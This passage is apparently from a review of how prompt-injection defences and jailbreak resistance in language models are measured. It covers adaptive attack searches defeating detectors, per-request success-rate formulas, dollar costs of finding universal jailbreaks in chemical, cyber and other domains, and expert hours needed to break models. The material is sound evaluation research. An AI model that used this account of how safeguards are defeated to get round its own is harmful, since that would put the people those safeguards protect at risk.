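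The 1% static ASR that Nasr and colleagues report for the simple defences is low mainly because the model already resisted the static attack. The figure is for spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, where the attack succeeded only 5% of the time without spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting lowered the static rate by just two points, and adaptive search needed a median of 14 queries to find its first success, compared with 13 on the undefended model.

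The adaptive ASR of over 95% also has an exception. On GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting lowered the adaptive ASR from 75% to 47%. That drop is too large to dismiss, although single runs of the search vary widely and Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would break this model as well. They appear to have tested only delimiters, the version of spotlighting that Hines and colleagues advise against, so the results don't show how well datamarking or encoding would do.

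Some detectors did little or no better than refusing requests at random. With Protect AI, the Gemini agent completed 53% as many tasks as without it, and the static attack succeeded 50% as often. Refusing 47% of requests at random would have done about as well. Model Armor did worse than random refusal, since the agent completed 79% as many tasks but the attack succeeded 93% as often. PIGuard and MELON did clearly better than random refusal because they stopped the static attack completely, though PIGuard also reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by almost half.

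Human attackers beat every defence they faced. Human attackers and the search both attempted 29 combinations of model, defence and task. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. The best individual among those who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%. As a group, people had an advantage because many of them worked on each combination, while the search had only one run.

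Nasr and colleagues warn that their results should not be used to rank the defences. They mostly followed each defence's original evaluation, so the tasks, models and definitions of success differ. Even the AgentDojo results aren't fully comparable, because they left out cases where Protect AI's detector made the attack impossible by deleting the information the attacker wanted. They also didn't test agents that commit to a plan before reading untrusted text, since most of the chosen attacks could not have succeeded against them, so the results don't show that every kind of defence fails.

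### What a win over a simple defence shows

A new defence can beat a simple one under static attacks merely because it fits those attacks better. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack succeeded 21% of the time against sandwiching and never against MELON. Under adaptive search, the rates were 95% and 89%, so most of MELON's lead disappeared. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack failed against all seven defences and the undefended model. In these same cases, adaptive success rates ranged from 47% to 81%.

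Such a fit is likely because developers often train detectors on published injections, and the benchmark may use very similar ones. Static attacks also go out of date. *JailbreakBench* first recorded a 47% success rate for GCG's prompts on GPT-3.5. After Chao and colleagues released the prompts, the rate on GPT models fell to about 5%, probably because OpenAI had patched the models.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found a similar gap in a model without an added defence. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes AgentDojo tests on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than the previous version. CAISI and the UK's AISI then used a random subset of the benchmark's office tasks to develop new attacks and tested them on the rest. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of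 the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81%.

CAISI measured the new attacks on tasks that the team had not used to develop them, so the 81% does not come from tuning to particular tasks. The attacks also worked in the benchmark's three other environments. In a further test with five malicious goals, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. The comparison shows how far the old attacks understated the model's weakness. However, CAISI reports no result for the new attacks on the previous version, so readers cannot tell whether the upgrade improved the model's resistance to them.

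To compare a new defence fairly with a simple one, researchers need to adapt the attack separately to each, with the same budget. If they adapt it only to the simple defence, the new one will look better than it is. The tests by Nasr and colleagues are hard to repeat for each defence on an equal budget. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) call them a valuable worst case, but neither reproducible nor scalable, because people often helped to create the attacks.

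*AutoDojo* offers a less demanding method. A language model rewrites an injection over a small number of rounds, using only the success rate of each version and no information about which defence is in place. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences and five models. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, five defences had kept the static attack's ASR close to zero. The adaptive attack raised ASR against four of them, including PIGuard, where it rose from 0% to 28.0%. It did not raise ASR against Progent, which restricts the actions an agent may take. This is better evidence for Progent than a static test would give, though an attacker with a larger budget might still succeed.

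Ma and colleagues also found that attacks work much better when the user leaves the choice of action open, for example by asking the agent to do whatever a message says. In such cases, defences that restrict an agent to what its user asked for have little information about which actions to allow. A comparison that uses only precise requests would therefore overstate how well these defences work.

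### Whether cheap defences stop unskilled attackers

Supporters of simple defences can reply that few attackers run an evolutionary search. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, saying that detectors are easy to install and can block some unsophisticated attacks. Jain and colleagues argued earlier that researchers should judge defences against realistic attackers, who have limited computing power and cannot see inside the system.

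The claim needs evidence about the attacks that unskilled people actually send. A static benchmark is only a rough substitute, and the benchmark results are mixed. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, AgentDojo's standard injection succeeded 30% of the time without a defence and at least 26% of the time with each of spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor. Only PIGuard and MELON stopped it completely.

The human competition comes closer, because Nasr and colleagues think less experienced participants may have sent most of the attacks. The researchers ran each challenge with and without a defence and measured the share of submissions that succeeded. This share was higher with spotlighting than without it on four of six models, and rose from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With PromptGuard it was higher on five of six. MELON lowered the share on five of six models, from 11.1% to 0.4% in the best case.

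Spotlighting and PromptGuard probably didn't help the attackers. The participants may have differed between challenges, and anyone could raise or lower the share by submitting many similar attempts. Each comparison also used only one task. These results don't refute the claim that simple defences stop unskilled attackers, but they don't support it for spotlighting or PromptGuard. A better experiment would randomly assign people of known skill to a defended or an undefended system.

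Supporters also need to count false alarms at a realistic attack rate. Jain and colleagues found that the basic perplexity filter wrongly flagged an average of 6% of harmless messages. If one message in 10,000 contained an injection, a filter with that error rate would flag about 600 harmless messages for every injection.

Unskilled attackers can also copy working attacks from skilled ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people attacked 13 models, and some families of attack worked across many models and tasks. To show that a simple defence protects against unskilled attackers, its supporters would have to test it with attacks that experts have adapted to it and then published.

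## Measuring how hard a defender is to break

Attackers break almost every defended language model given enough effort, so testers increasingly measure how much effort a break takes, in attempts, queries, money or hours of expert work. Each of these measures leaves something out, and two defenders can rank in a different order depending on which one testers use.

### Success within a number of attempts

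The simplest scale is the attack success rate (ASR) at different budgets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the model's resistance to multi-turn jailbreaks this way. At a budget of $n$ attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

Testers don't need a new experiment for every budget. They can make $M$ attempts at each request, store the results, and ask what an attacker with only $N$ of those attempts would have achieved. If $k$ of the $M$ attempts succeeded, there are $\binom{M}{N}$ ways to choose $N$ of them, and $\binom{M-k}{N}$ of these choices contain only failures. Averaged over $n$ requests, the estimated share that the attacker breaks within $N$ attempts is

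$$\widehat{\text{ASR}}(N)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-\frac{\binom{M-k_i}{N}}{\binom{M}{N}}\right]$$

Researchers who test code-writing models call this formula pass@k. It is correct on average if the attempts at each request are independent and $N$ is no larger than $M$. Putting the observed rate $k/M$ into $1-(1-k/M)^N$ instead gives results that are too low on average. For a request with one success in 100 attempts, this simpler calculation gives a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts.

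An example shows why the budget matters. Testers attack two defenders with 100 harmful requests and make 100 attempts at each request, or 10,000 attempts per defender. Defender X yields to 0.2% of attempts, spread evenly over the requests. Its 20 successes fall on about 18 different requests, because a couple are hit twice. Defender Y yields to 4.4% of attempts, but all 440 successes fall on ten requests, 44 on each.

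| Attempts per request | Requests lost by X | Requests lost by Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 50 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 18 | 10 |

A single attempt is 22 times as likely to succeed against Y as against X, but within 100 attempts, attackers succeed on almost twice as many requests against X. The two curves cross at just over 50 attempts.

Which defender is better depends on how long an attacker can keep trying. If the provider suspends an account after ten refused requests, X is much safer. If attackers can open new accounts freely, Y protects more requests, although it matters a great deal which ten requests it fails to protect.

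Testers have to apply the formula to each request separately. If they pooled Y's attempts and assumed a 4.4% chance of success per attempt on every request, they would predict that an attacker breaks 99 of the 100 requests within 100 attempts each, when the real number is ten.

The stored attempts also can't show what happens beyond 100. If X's rate stays constant, it would lose about 86 requests within 1,000 attempts. Y might still lose only ten, or many more. A request that survived 100 independent attempts could still have a success rate of almost 3% per attempt, in which case an attacker who kept trying would soon succeed.

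To predict attack success at larger budgets, researchers need a model of how difficulty varies between requests. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) offers one for best-of-N jailbreaking, in which the attacker sends many random variations of a request without learning from the replies. In this model, the curve of success rate against number of attempts depends largely on the average barrier, which reflects how rarely a typical request succeeds, and on how much that barrier varies across requests. When it varies widely, some requests succeed almost immediately while others take many attempts.

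Biroli fitted the statistical model to results from five small open models and found that data from up to 100 variations predicted the success rate at 10,000. Earlier researchers had described the growth in success as a power law, in which multiplying the budget by a given amount always divides the number of surviving requests by the same factor. In Biroli's data that factor drifts as the budget grows, so a power law fitted to small budgets would give misleading predictions for large ones.

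The fitted values for two real models show the same pattern as X and Y. The spread is wide for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and narrow for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Those values imply that one attempt breaks about 20% of requests on the Llama model and 5% on the Qwen model. Within 100 attempts the order reverses, with about 85% broken on Llama and 97% on Qwen. Biroli chose the strength of the random variations separately for each model, so these figures don't compare the two fairly. Most of the experiments also added noise inside the model, which an outside attacker can't do, and the method doesn't cover attacks that learn from earlier replies.

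"Attempt" also needs a definition. In the main experiments, Biroli drew 100 variations of each request and sampled 300 answers from the model for each variation, which makes 30,000 attempts per request. Answers to the same variation tend to succeed or fail together, so an attacker with 300 attempts would generally do better with 300 variations than with one variation repeated 300 times. A report that gives only the total number of attempts omits how they were divided between variations and repeats.

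Two figures from OpenAI show how much the size of an improvement can depend on the scale used. In the company's own test of indirect prompt injection, GPT-6 Astra handled 99.79% of queries safely, up from 96.23%, so failures fell by a factor of 18. In a Gray Swan test with 1,810 selected attacks, the estimated attack success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a factor of only about three.

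The larger budget explains little of this gap. If the attempts in the company's own test were independent, moving from one attempt to 15 would lower the factor only from 18 to 14. The rest must come from differences between the two tests, such as the choice of attacks, or from successes concentrated on a few scenarios, as with Defender Y.

### Queries to the first success

Testers often report how many queries an attack needed before it first succeeded. The number is easy to understand, but it exists only for requests where the attack eventually succeeded.

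In the example, the first success takes about two attempts on average against Y's ten weak requests and about 49 against X's 18. A tester who reported only these averages would conclude that Y is more than 20 times easier to break than X, and would leave out the 90 requests on which Y never failed.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends before every patient has relapsed. They record that each remaining patient went at least that long without a relapse, rather than discarding these patients or counting them as relapsed on the last day. Such observations are called censored. Testers can treat unbroken requests the same way and plot the share of requests still unbroken after each number of queries. Biroli does this, because leaving out the unbroken requests would have made the models look weaker than they were.

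Query counts also leave out how hard each query is to make. GCG's 256,000 queries run on a model the attacker has downloaded, so nobody monitors them and the attacker mainly needs computing time. Sending the same number to a commercial chatbot would cost money and probably get the account suspended. An evolutionary search may need only a few hundred queries, but it also needs a second language model to write each new attempt.

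The amount of computation used in an attack is a similarly limited measure of difficulty. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 GPU hours on Nvidia's A100 chip for automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. That shows how seriously the company looked, but not how hard the model is to break, because a poor search can use any amount of computation.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak

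Testers can add up different kinds of effort by expressing each in money. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to compare the safeguards of commercial models. The researchers, from the non-profit FAR.AI, tested the models in June and July 2026.

By one definition, a jailbreak is universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber. This definition is demanding, and an attacker whose jailbreak meets it can expect an answer to most questions in that domain without searching for a new jailbreak each time.

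The team collected 67 known techniques and combined them in two ways. For the random search, a program drew 1,000 combinations without regard to what usually works. For the expert-guided search, one experienced red-teamer specified 500. Testing every combination on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so each went through three rounds, separately for each model and domain:

1. The combination had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests.
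2. It then had to succeed on at least 12 of 24 new ones.
3. It counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the domain's full set of 72.

The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's list was half as long but produced 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. The share of combinations that worked rose from 6.3% to 77% on Grok and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini. Neither search found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

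The expert did better mostly by concentrating on techniques that work. Across the ten pairings of Grok or Gemini with a domain, the success rates of the two searches had a rank correlation of 0.93. For these two models, random search located the weak points well but badly understated how weak they were against a skilled attacker.

#### How the dollar figures come about

The headline price is the money spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Timm and colleagues note that this average doesn't quite measure what matters to an attacker, who needs only one jailbreak, and that ten small variations on the same idea shouldn't count as ten separate weaknesses.

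They therefore also estimate what an attacker would spend on finding the first one. The attacker takes combinations in random order, tries each on eight requests, and drops it if it fails on more than half. A combination that survives gets a full test on 103 requests, enough to distinguish a true success rate of 85% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence. The attacker stops at the first combination that passes. Roughly,

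$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per query} \times \text{queries per combination} \times \frac{\text{combinations in the pool}}{\text{expected number that pass}} \times \text{redundancy}$$

The redundancy factor is 1 if the successful combinations have nothing in common, and grows as they come to resemble one another.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
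| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The order of the models is more robust than the prices. If the attacker skips the quick trial on eight requests and gives every combination the full test, the price of a chemical jailbreak for Grok rises from $102 to $719, and the price of a cyber jailbreak for Gemini rises from $581 to about $6,200. Timm and colleagues varied this and other settings, and Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini.

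The order of the domains seems less stable. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports an average price of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain and describes this as its weakest domain. In the table, however, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke, possibly because many of its cyber jailbreaks are similar, which lowers the average price but not the cost of finding the first. The two methods therefore lead to opposite conclusions about where Grok most needs better safeguards.

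Both methods also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They leave out the cost of building it and the pay of the expert who chose the 500 combinations. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states that the figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not its market price.

#### What a lower bound means

Entries that begin with "over" are censored, like the unbroken requests above. When a search finds nothing, the expected number of passing combinations is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues replace the zero with 3, using a standard rule for studies that observe no events. If more than about 3 in 1,000 combinations were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would include at least one of them over 95% of the time. Finding none therefore implies, with 95% confidence, that an attacker would have to try at least about 333 combinations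 on average. The bound is the cost of those attempts.

This kind of bound grows with the tester's effort. If the team had tried 2,000 combinations and again found nothing, the bound would have been about twice as high, even though the defender was the same. The bound is also on the average effort needed to find a jailbreak. If exactly 3 in 1,000 combinations worked, about one attacker in ten would find one with less than a tenth of that effort.

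Every empty cell in the table has the same bound, so the table can't be used to rank the defenders that survived. Claude Fable 5 may be far more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, or far less. The measure also doesn't distinguish either model's defences from Grok's in biology.

The judge's errors may partly explain the empty cells in biology. An answer counted as a success only if it passed three automatic checks. On 600 answers that people had also labelled, the checks wrongly recorded a success for 2.3% of harmless answers but missed 23.6% of real successes. If they missed successes at that rate for every jailbreak, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a recorded success rate of 75%. In biology the checks missed a third of real successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would usually have scored below 75%.

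The effect is probably smaller than this calculation suggests, since the checks are more likely to miss thin, borderline answers than the full ones that a strong jailbreak produces. The expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3, so it was possible to meet the bar. But the miss rate in the cyber domain was only 11.4%, so some of the apparent difference between domains may come from the judge. Timm and colleagues argue that the misses don't affect comparisons between models, because the miss rates for Gemini and Grok 4.3 were similar. However, they couldn't calculate a rate for models from Anthropic or OpenAI, whose labelled answers contained no real successes.

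The most serious limit is that Timm and colleagues used only static attacks, because adaptive ones were too expensive to run at scale. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can work especially well against the most robust targets. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an adaptive attack that automatically generates universal jailbreaks, even against the best-defended systems. The bound of $14,200 is therefore weak evidence about attackers who use this method.

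### Hours of expert work

Experts can adapt to whatever a defence does, so the time they need to break it is a natural measure for strong defenders. AISI measures how long its specialists take to develop a universal jailbreak that gets answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The accuracy requirement excludes jailbreaks that make a model comply but ruin its answers.

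AISI reported in 2025 that one system took 10 minutes to break and another took 7 hours. The expert who broke the first system found and applied a publicly known weakness, while the team that broke the second had to invent a new attack. The 10 minutes is therefore mostly the time it takes to look up the weakness, and the attack would have taken much longer before somebody published it.

The time experts need to break a single model also varies with the type of harm. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at AISI, gives about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers often build their strongest filters for biology alone, so a figure for that domain doesn't represent the whole model. Davies also describes open-weight models, which anyone can download, as 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Users of open-weight models can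 switch off any added filter.

More recently, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including requests that an agent carries out in several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. The security site Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI says it reproduced and fixed those attacks, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

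These results seem at odds with the AI Security Leaderboard, where testing found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's fixes may explain part of the difference, because FAR.AI tested the models after AISI did. But *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, published by AI Frontiers, also reports a jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Most likely, the two scales measure different things. A large random mixture of known techniques fails on the leaderboard, but AISI's results show that a few skilled people with time to think can still succeed.

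An outsider would probably need longer than AISI. In an earlier collaboration on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI's testers unpublished prototypes, helpful-only versions of the model, and the internal reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some protections so that they could examine others one at a time. A tester who can attack each layer separately will finish sooner than one who sees only a refusal. AISI also expects a novice would take far longer than its experts.

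The hours recorded for breaking a system also come from a small number of people, usually with one result per system, and nobody knows how much the time would vary with a different team. A team that has just broken one version of a model has already done most of the work of breaking the next. Timing usually stops at the first success, so it doesn't show whether the defender has one serious weakness or many. Testers could resolve some of these doubts by giving several teams of similar skill the same access and publishing every time, including those of the teams that failed.

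### Defenders arranged in levels

Testers can also measure effort by setting an attacker against a series of increasingly strong defenders and reporting how far the attacker gets. Public games and competitions have produced several such series, but their designers usually decided the order before anyone had attacked the defenders.

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff et al., 2023) describes HackAPrompt, a competition in which contestants had to make a language model produce a particular output on ten levels. The organisers made the levels harder by adding instructions to the model's prompt and restricting what contestants could type. The last level accepted only emoji, and nobody solved it.

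The number of attempts at each level only partly confirms the intended order of difficulty. Most attempts in the competition's practice area went to levels 7, 9, 4 and 1, whereas a steady rise in difficulty might have produced a steady rise in attempts until people gave up. But the number of attempts depends on interest as well as difficulty. An easy first level attracts everyone who is curious, and a nearly impossible one may attract few people for long. The competition's success rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. About 8% of prompts in the practice area succeeded, compared with about 83% of those formally submitted, because contestants mostly submitted prompts that had already worked.

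In Gandalf, a game by the security company Lakera, players try to get a password out of a chatbot. On the first level the chatbot has no protection, and on the second its instructions are to keep the password secret. Later levels add checks on the chatbot's answers and on the player's messages, and level 7 combines the defences.

Players have to pass each level before they see the next, which distorts the pass rates. If 500 experts and 500 beginners attempt a level, and 90% of the experts and 20% of the beginners pass, 550 of the 1,000 players go on. Suppose the next level is harder for both groups, and 80% of the remaining experts and 10% of the remaining beginners pass, or 370 of the 550 players. The pass rate has still risen from 55% to 67%, because most of the beginners failed the earlier level.

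Random assignment removes this problem. For *Gandalf the Red* (2025), Pfister and colleagues ran a version of the game that randomly assigned players to different set-ups, and published 279,000 attacks from it. If similar players face each defence, a difference in their success is much better evidence that the defences differ.

LLMail-Inject, a 2025 paper by Abdelnabi and colleagues, describes a competition of the same name in which contestants sent emails to a simulated assistant to make it take an action its user had not requested. The organisers combined four email scenarios, two language models and five defensive set-ups, one of which used all the individual defences together. They treated the resulting 40 combinations as separate levels and did not arrange them in a single order of difficulty. The 839 participants sent about 208,000 different attacks. The scoring took account of how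 many teams had solved each level, so it based difficulty on the results and not only on the designers' expectations.

Part of the ranking of defences by strength can be known before testing. If every defence can only block, a system that combines them stops everything that any one of them would stop, so a fixed attack can't succeed more often against the combination than against any single defence. But we can only find out whether a detector is stronger than a reminder in the prompt by attacking both.

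Lakera's b3 benchmark (Bazinska et al., *Breaking Agent Backbones*, 2025) covers ten situations in which an agent might be attacked, each with three levels of defence. The first level has a simple prompt, the second has stronger instructions, and in the third the model also judges its own output. The attacks are a subset of about 194,000 that players of another Lakera game wrote.

The strength of the third level depends on how well the model under test catches its own mistakes. A capable model may catch most of them, while a weak one may approve nearly everything, so level 3 can improve the defence a lot or hardly at all. The order of difficulty may differ between models, and testers have to check it for each one.

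A graded series of defenders can serve as a scale only if there is evidence that similar attackers do worse on each level than on the one before, and that the steps are large enough to show up despite ordinary variation. Even then, the level numbers give only an order, so an attacker who reaches level 6 has not shown twice the skill of one who stops at level 3.

### Why a baseline has to be dated

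A defender that never changes still becomes easier to break. Attackers invent new methods, copy published ones and use better language models to write their attacks. A figure such as "seven hours" therefore describes how hard a defender was to break at the time of the test.

Panfilov and colleagues studied the last of these causes in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025). They had language models attack one another in more than 500 pairings and compared the results with each model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. More capable models were better attackers, but the capability gap between attacker and target mattered most. Success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. For a fixed target, the team could predict the success rate from the size of the gap.

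If this pattern holds, the ASR against an old baseline model will rise as new attackers appear, even though the model hasn't changed. The rise will be slow near the lower and upper limits of ASR, but between them, one new generation of attackers could turn a difficult baseline into an easy one.

AISI's evidence points in a somewhat different direction. In data from a public competition with human attackers, a model's score on difficult science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in its robustness. AISI concludes that robustness depends mainly on how much work a developer puts into safeguards. Both findings can be true, because Panfilov and colleagues mostly measured the resistance models get from their own training, whereas developers of commercial systems add very different amounts of protection. Still, AISI's result is a reason not to predict a particular defender's difficulty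 from capability scores alone.

Drift can also make an improvement look smaller than it was. AISI ran the 10-minute and 7-hour tests six months apart. If its experts became more skilled between the tests, the second system would have taken them more than 7 hours at their earlier skill level, so the factor of 40 understates the difference between the two defenders.

Testers can correct for attackers' improvement over time by attacking an old defender again. Suppose a reference model took an expert 60 minutes to break last year but takes experts 20 minutes now. A new model that takes 60 minutes is then three times as hard for today's attackers to break as the reference, so last year's figure should not appear next to this year's. The rerun needs people who haven't attacked the reference before, because others may remember what worked.

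Fixed collections of attacks become easier for models to resist as developers train against them. OpenAI has dropped two of its older prompt injection tests because recent models pass nearly all the cases in them.

When a model's score changes, it is often hard to tell whether the model or the test changed. On the *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a regular ranking by the security company F5, GPT-5.4 Nano's score fell from 91.49 to 74.73 between editions. The attacks may have become stronger, the scoring may have changed, or OpenAI may have altered the model. A second model whose weights had certainly stayed the same would help to separate these explanations. If its score had fallen by a similar amount, the cause would probably be the attacks or the scoring.

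Commercial models make poor references because their developers update the safeguards without notice and eventually withdraw the models. An open-weight model stays available unchanged, and testers can store it with its filters and settings, and the judge. It will usually be weaker than the best commercial systems, so every attack may soon succeed against it. Testers then have to add a stronger reference while both can still be measured side by side.

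## Ranking attack methods on a set of defenders

Researchers who propose a new attack usually run it and older attacks on the same defenders, then rank the attacks by their success. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing attack success rates (ASRs) often gives no sound basis for saying which attack is better. Even if every measurement is sound, the ranking depends on which defenders the researchers include and how they combine the results.

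In this invented example, testers run three attacks against four defenders, ranging from D0, an undefended model, to D3, the strongest. Each entry is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds. Assume that there were enough requests to rule out chance, and that the testers tuned all three attacks equally well, which often doesn't happen in real comparisons.

| Attack | D0 | D1 | D2 | D3 | Mean |
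|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.498 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.488 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.388 |

Across all four defenders, A has the highest mean, just ahead of B. On D2 and D3 alone, the order reverses, with means of 0.055 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.275 for C. The inventor of attack A could get a favourable ranking without dishonesty by leaving out D3 because attacking it takes a lot of resources.

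Near-duplicate defenders also affect the ranking. Two chatbots from different companies may be built on the same model and respond to attacks in almost the same way. Adding a second copy of D1 increases A's lead over B from 0.01 to 0.068. Adding a second copy of D2 instead puts B in first place, with 0.450 to A's 0.418, even though B is not the best attack on any of the four defenders.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example from ordinary benchmarks. Three systems average 86, 85 and 84 points on three tasks. Adding a fourth task that is a minor variant of the third changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88, moving the last system to first place.

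Researchers can check for this problem by leaving out one defender at a time. In the invented example, A stays first when D0, D2 or D3 is left out, but without D1 it falls to last place, scoring 0.363 to B's 0.450. A's overall lead therefore depends on D1.

### Rules for combining the results

Researchers can also change the winner by combining the same numbers differently:

| Rule | A | B | C | First place |
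|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ASR | 0.498 | 0.488 | 0.388 | A |
| Mean log odds of success | −0.18 | 0.08 | −0.50 | B |
| Mean rank | 2 | 2 | 2 | Three-way tie |
| Lowest ASR on any defender | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.20 | C |
| Mean share of the best ASR on each defender | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.76 | C |

The mean ASR gives a difference of ten percentage points the same weight wherever it occurs. A's lead of 30 points on D1 therefore counts for more than B's lead of 9 points on D3, although B succeeds ten times as often as A there. Testers can instead average the log odds of each success rate $p$, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1. B's lead on D3 then counts for more than A's on D1, and B ranks first. But an attack that never succeeds on some defender has log odds of minus infinity, so testers must adjust such results before averaging.

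Ranking attacks by their lowest ASR is a worst-case rule that favours an attack that works at least sometimes on every defender. Someone who evaluates a defender needs a different worst case, the highest ASR that any attack achieves on it. Attack A achieves the highest ASR on D0 and D1, and attack C does on D2 and D3, so the evaluator should run both regardless of their overall ranking. Attack B never achieves the highest ASR, but it might still succeed on some requests where the other two fail.

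The attack that best breaks a strong defender may be poor at telling defenders apart. When an attack fails, the odds that a defender is like D3 rather than D0 are multiplied by the ratio of the attack's failure rates on the two. That ratio is 0.99/0.02, or 49.5, for A and 0.80/0.40, or 2, for C. A is therefore the better attack to start with when testing whether an unfamiliar chatbot is weak, and C is better for testing whether D3 can be broken.

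### Ratings on a single scale

Chess organisations rate players by who beats whom, so that a win against a strong opponent counts for more. The Elo system does this, and it rests on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two ratings. To apply the model to attacks, researchers can treat every attempt as a match between an attack $a$ and a defender $d$:

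$$P(a \text{ succeeds against } d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_a-\delta_d)}}$$

Here $\theta_a$ is the strength of the attack and $\delta_d$ the difficulty of the defender. Researchers choose the values that best fit the results.

Educational testers use the same formula in item response theory, with students in place of attacks and exam questions in place of defenders. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) describes a version with additional parameters for each question, including discrimination, which measures how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability.

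Ratings are most useful when some attacks haven't been tested on every defender. If one attack has been tested only on hard defenders, its mean ASR will look poor next to that of an attack tested only on easy ones. A rating model can adjust for this if enough other attacks have been tested on both groups.

A model with one strength per attack and one difficulty per defender keeps the attacks in the same order on every defender. If $\theta_A>\theta_C$, then $\theta_A-\delta_d>\theta_C-\delta_d$ for every defender $d$, so the model always predicts a higher success rate for A than for C. The gap may shrink to almost nothing on very easy or very hard defenders, but it can't change sign. Giving each defender its own discrimination doesn't change the order, because a stronger attack still does better on every defender.

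The single scale is therefore wrong if A does better on one defender and C on another, by margins too large to be due to chance. In the example, A's odds of success are about 33 times C's on D0 but only a twenty-fifth of C's on D3, whereas under the model, this ratio should be the same for every defender. With 100 requests per defender, 98 successes for A and 95 for B on D0 could easily be luck, but 1 success for A and 20 for C on D3 could not.

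The fitting procedure still produces ratings when the model is wrong. In the example, the best fit ranks A first, B second and C third. It predicts success rates on D3 of 12.5% for A and 6.7% for C, but the true rates are 1% and 20%. Readers can't detect this error from the ratings alone, so researchers should also compare the predicted rates with the true ones.

The fitted ratings also put these attacks in the same order as mean ASR. Balduzzi and colleagues show that Elo ratings stop changing when each player's predicted number of wins equals the actual number. The same condition applies when the players are attacks and defenders, so if every attack makes the same number of attempts against every defender, the attack with the higher mean ASR always gets the higher rating. The rating is then as sensitive to the choice of defenders as mean ASR is.

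Another approach compares attacks in pairs, and an attack wins when it succeeds on a request where the other fails. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, compares 29 language models in pairs. Llama 3.1 405B had a good average because it answered many easy questions, but it lost comparisons with models that solved harder ones. With only two attacks, this method gives the same order as their average success rates, because requests on which both succeed or both fail drop out and the difference between wins and losses equals the difference in total successes. With more attacks, ratings can differ from the averages because they also depend on which attacks are being compared.

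Single rating scales also fit badly in other fields. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites a study of matches between about 200 chess programs in which the Bradley-Terry model fitted poorly. Balduzzi and colleagues examined three Go programs: Zen and two versions of AlphaGo. The first AlphaGo version beat the second 70% of the time, the second always beat Zen, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of these three pairings.

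Balduzzi and colleagues corrected all three predictions by giving each program two extra numbers that describe such cycles. For attacks, it may be enough to add a slope for how quickly success falls as defenders get harder. Attack A would have a steep slope and attack C a shallow one. This fits the table better, but attacks whose curves cross no longer have an overall order. Researchers can instead report where the curves cross, such as between D1 and D2 in the example.

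### Nash averaging

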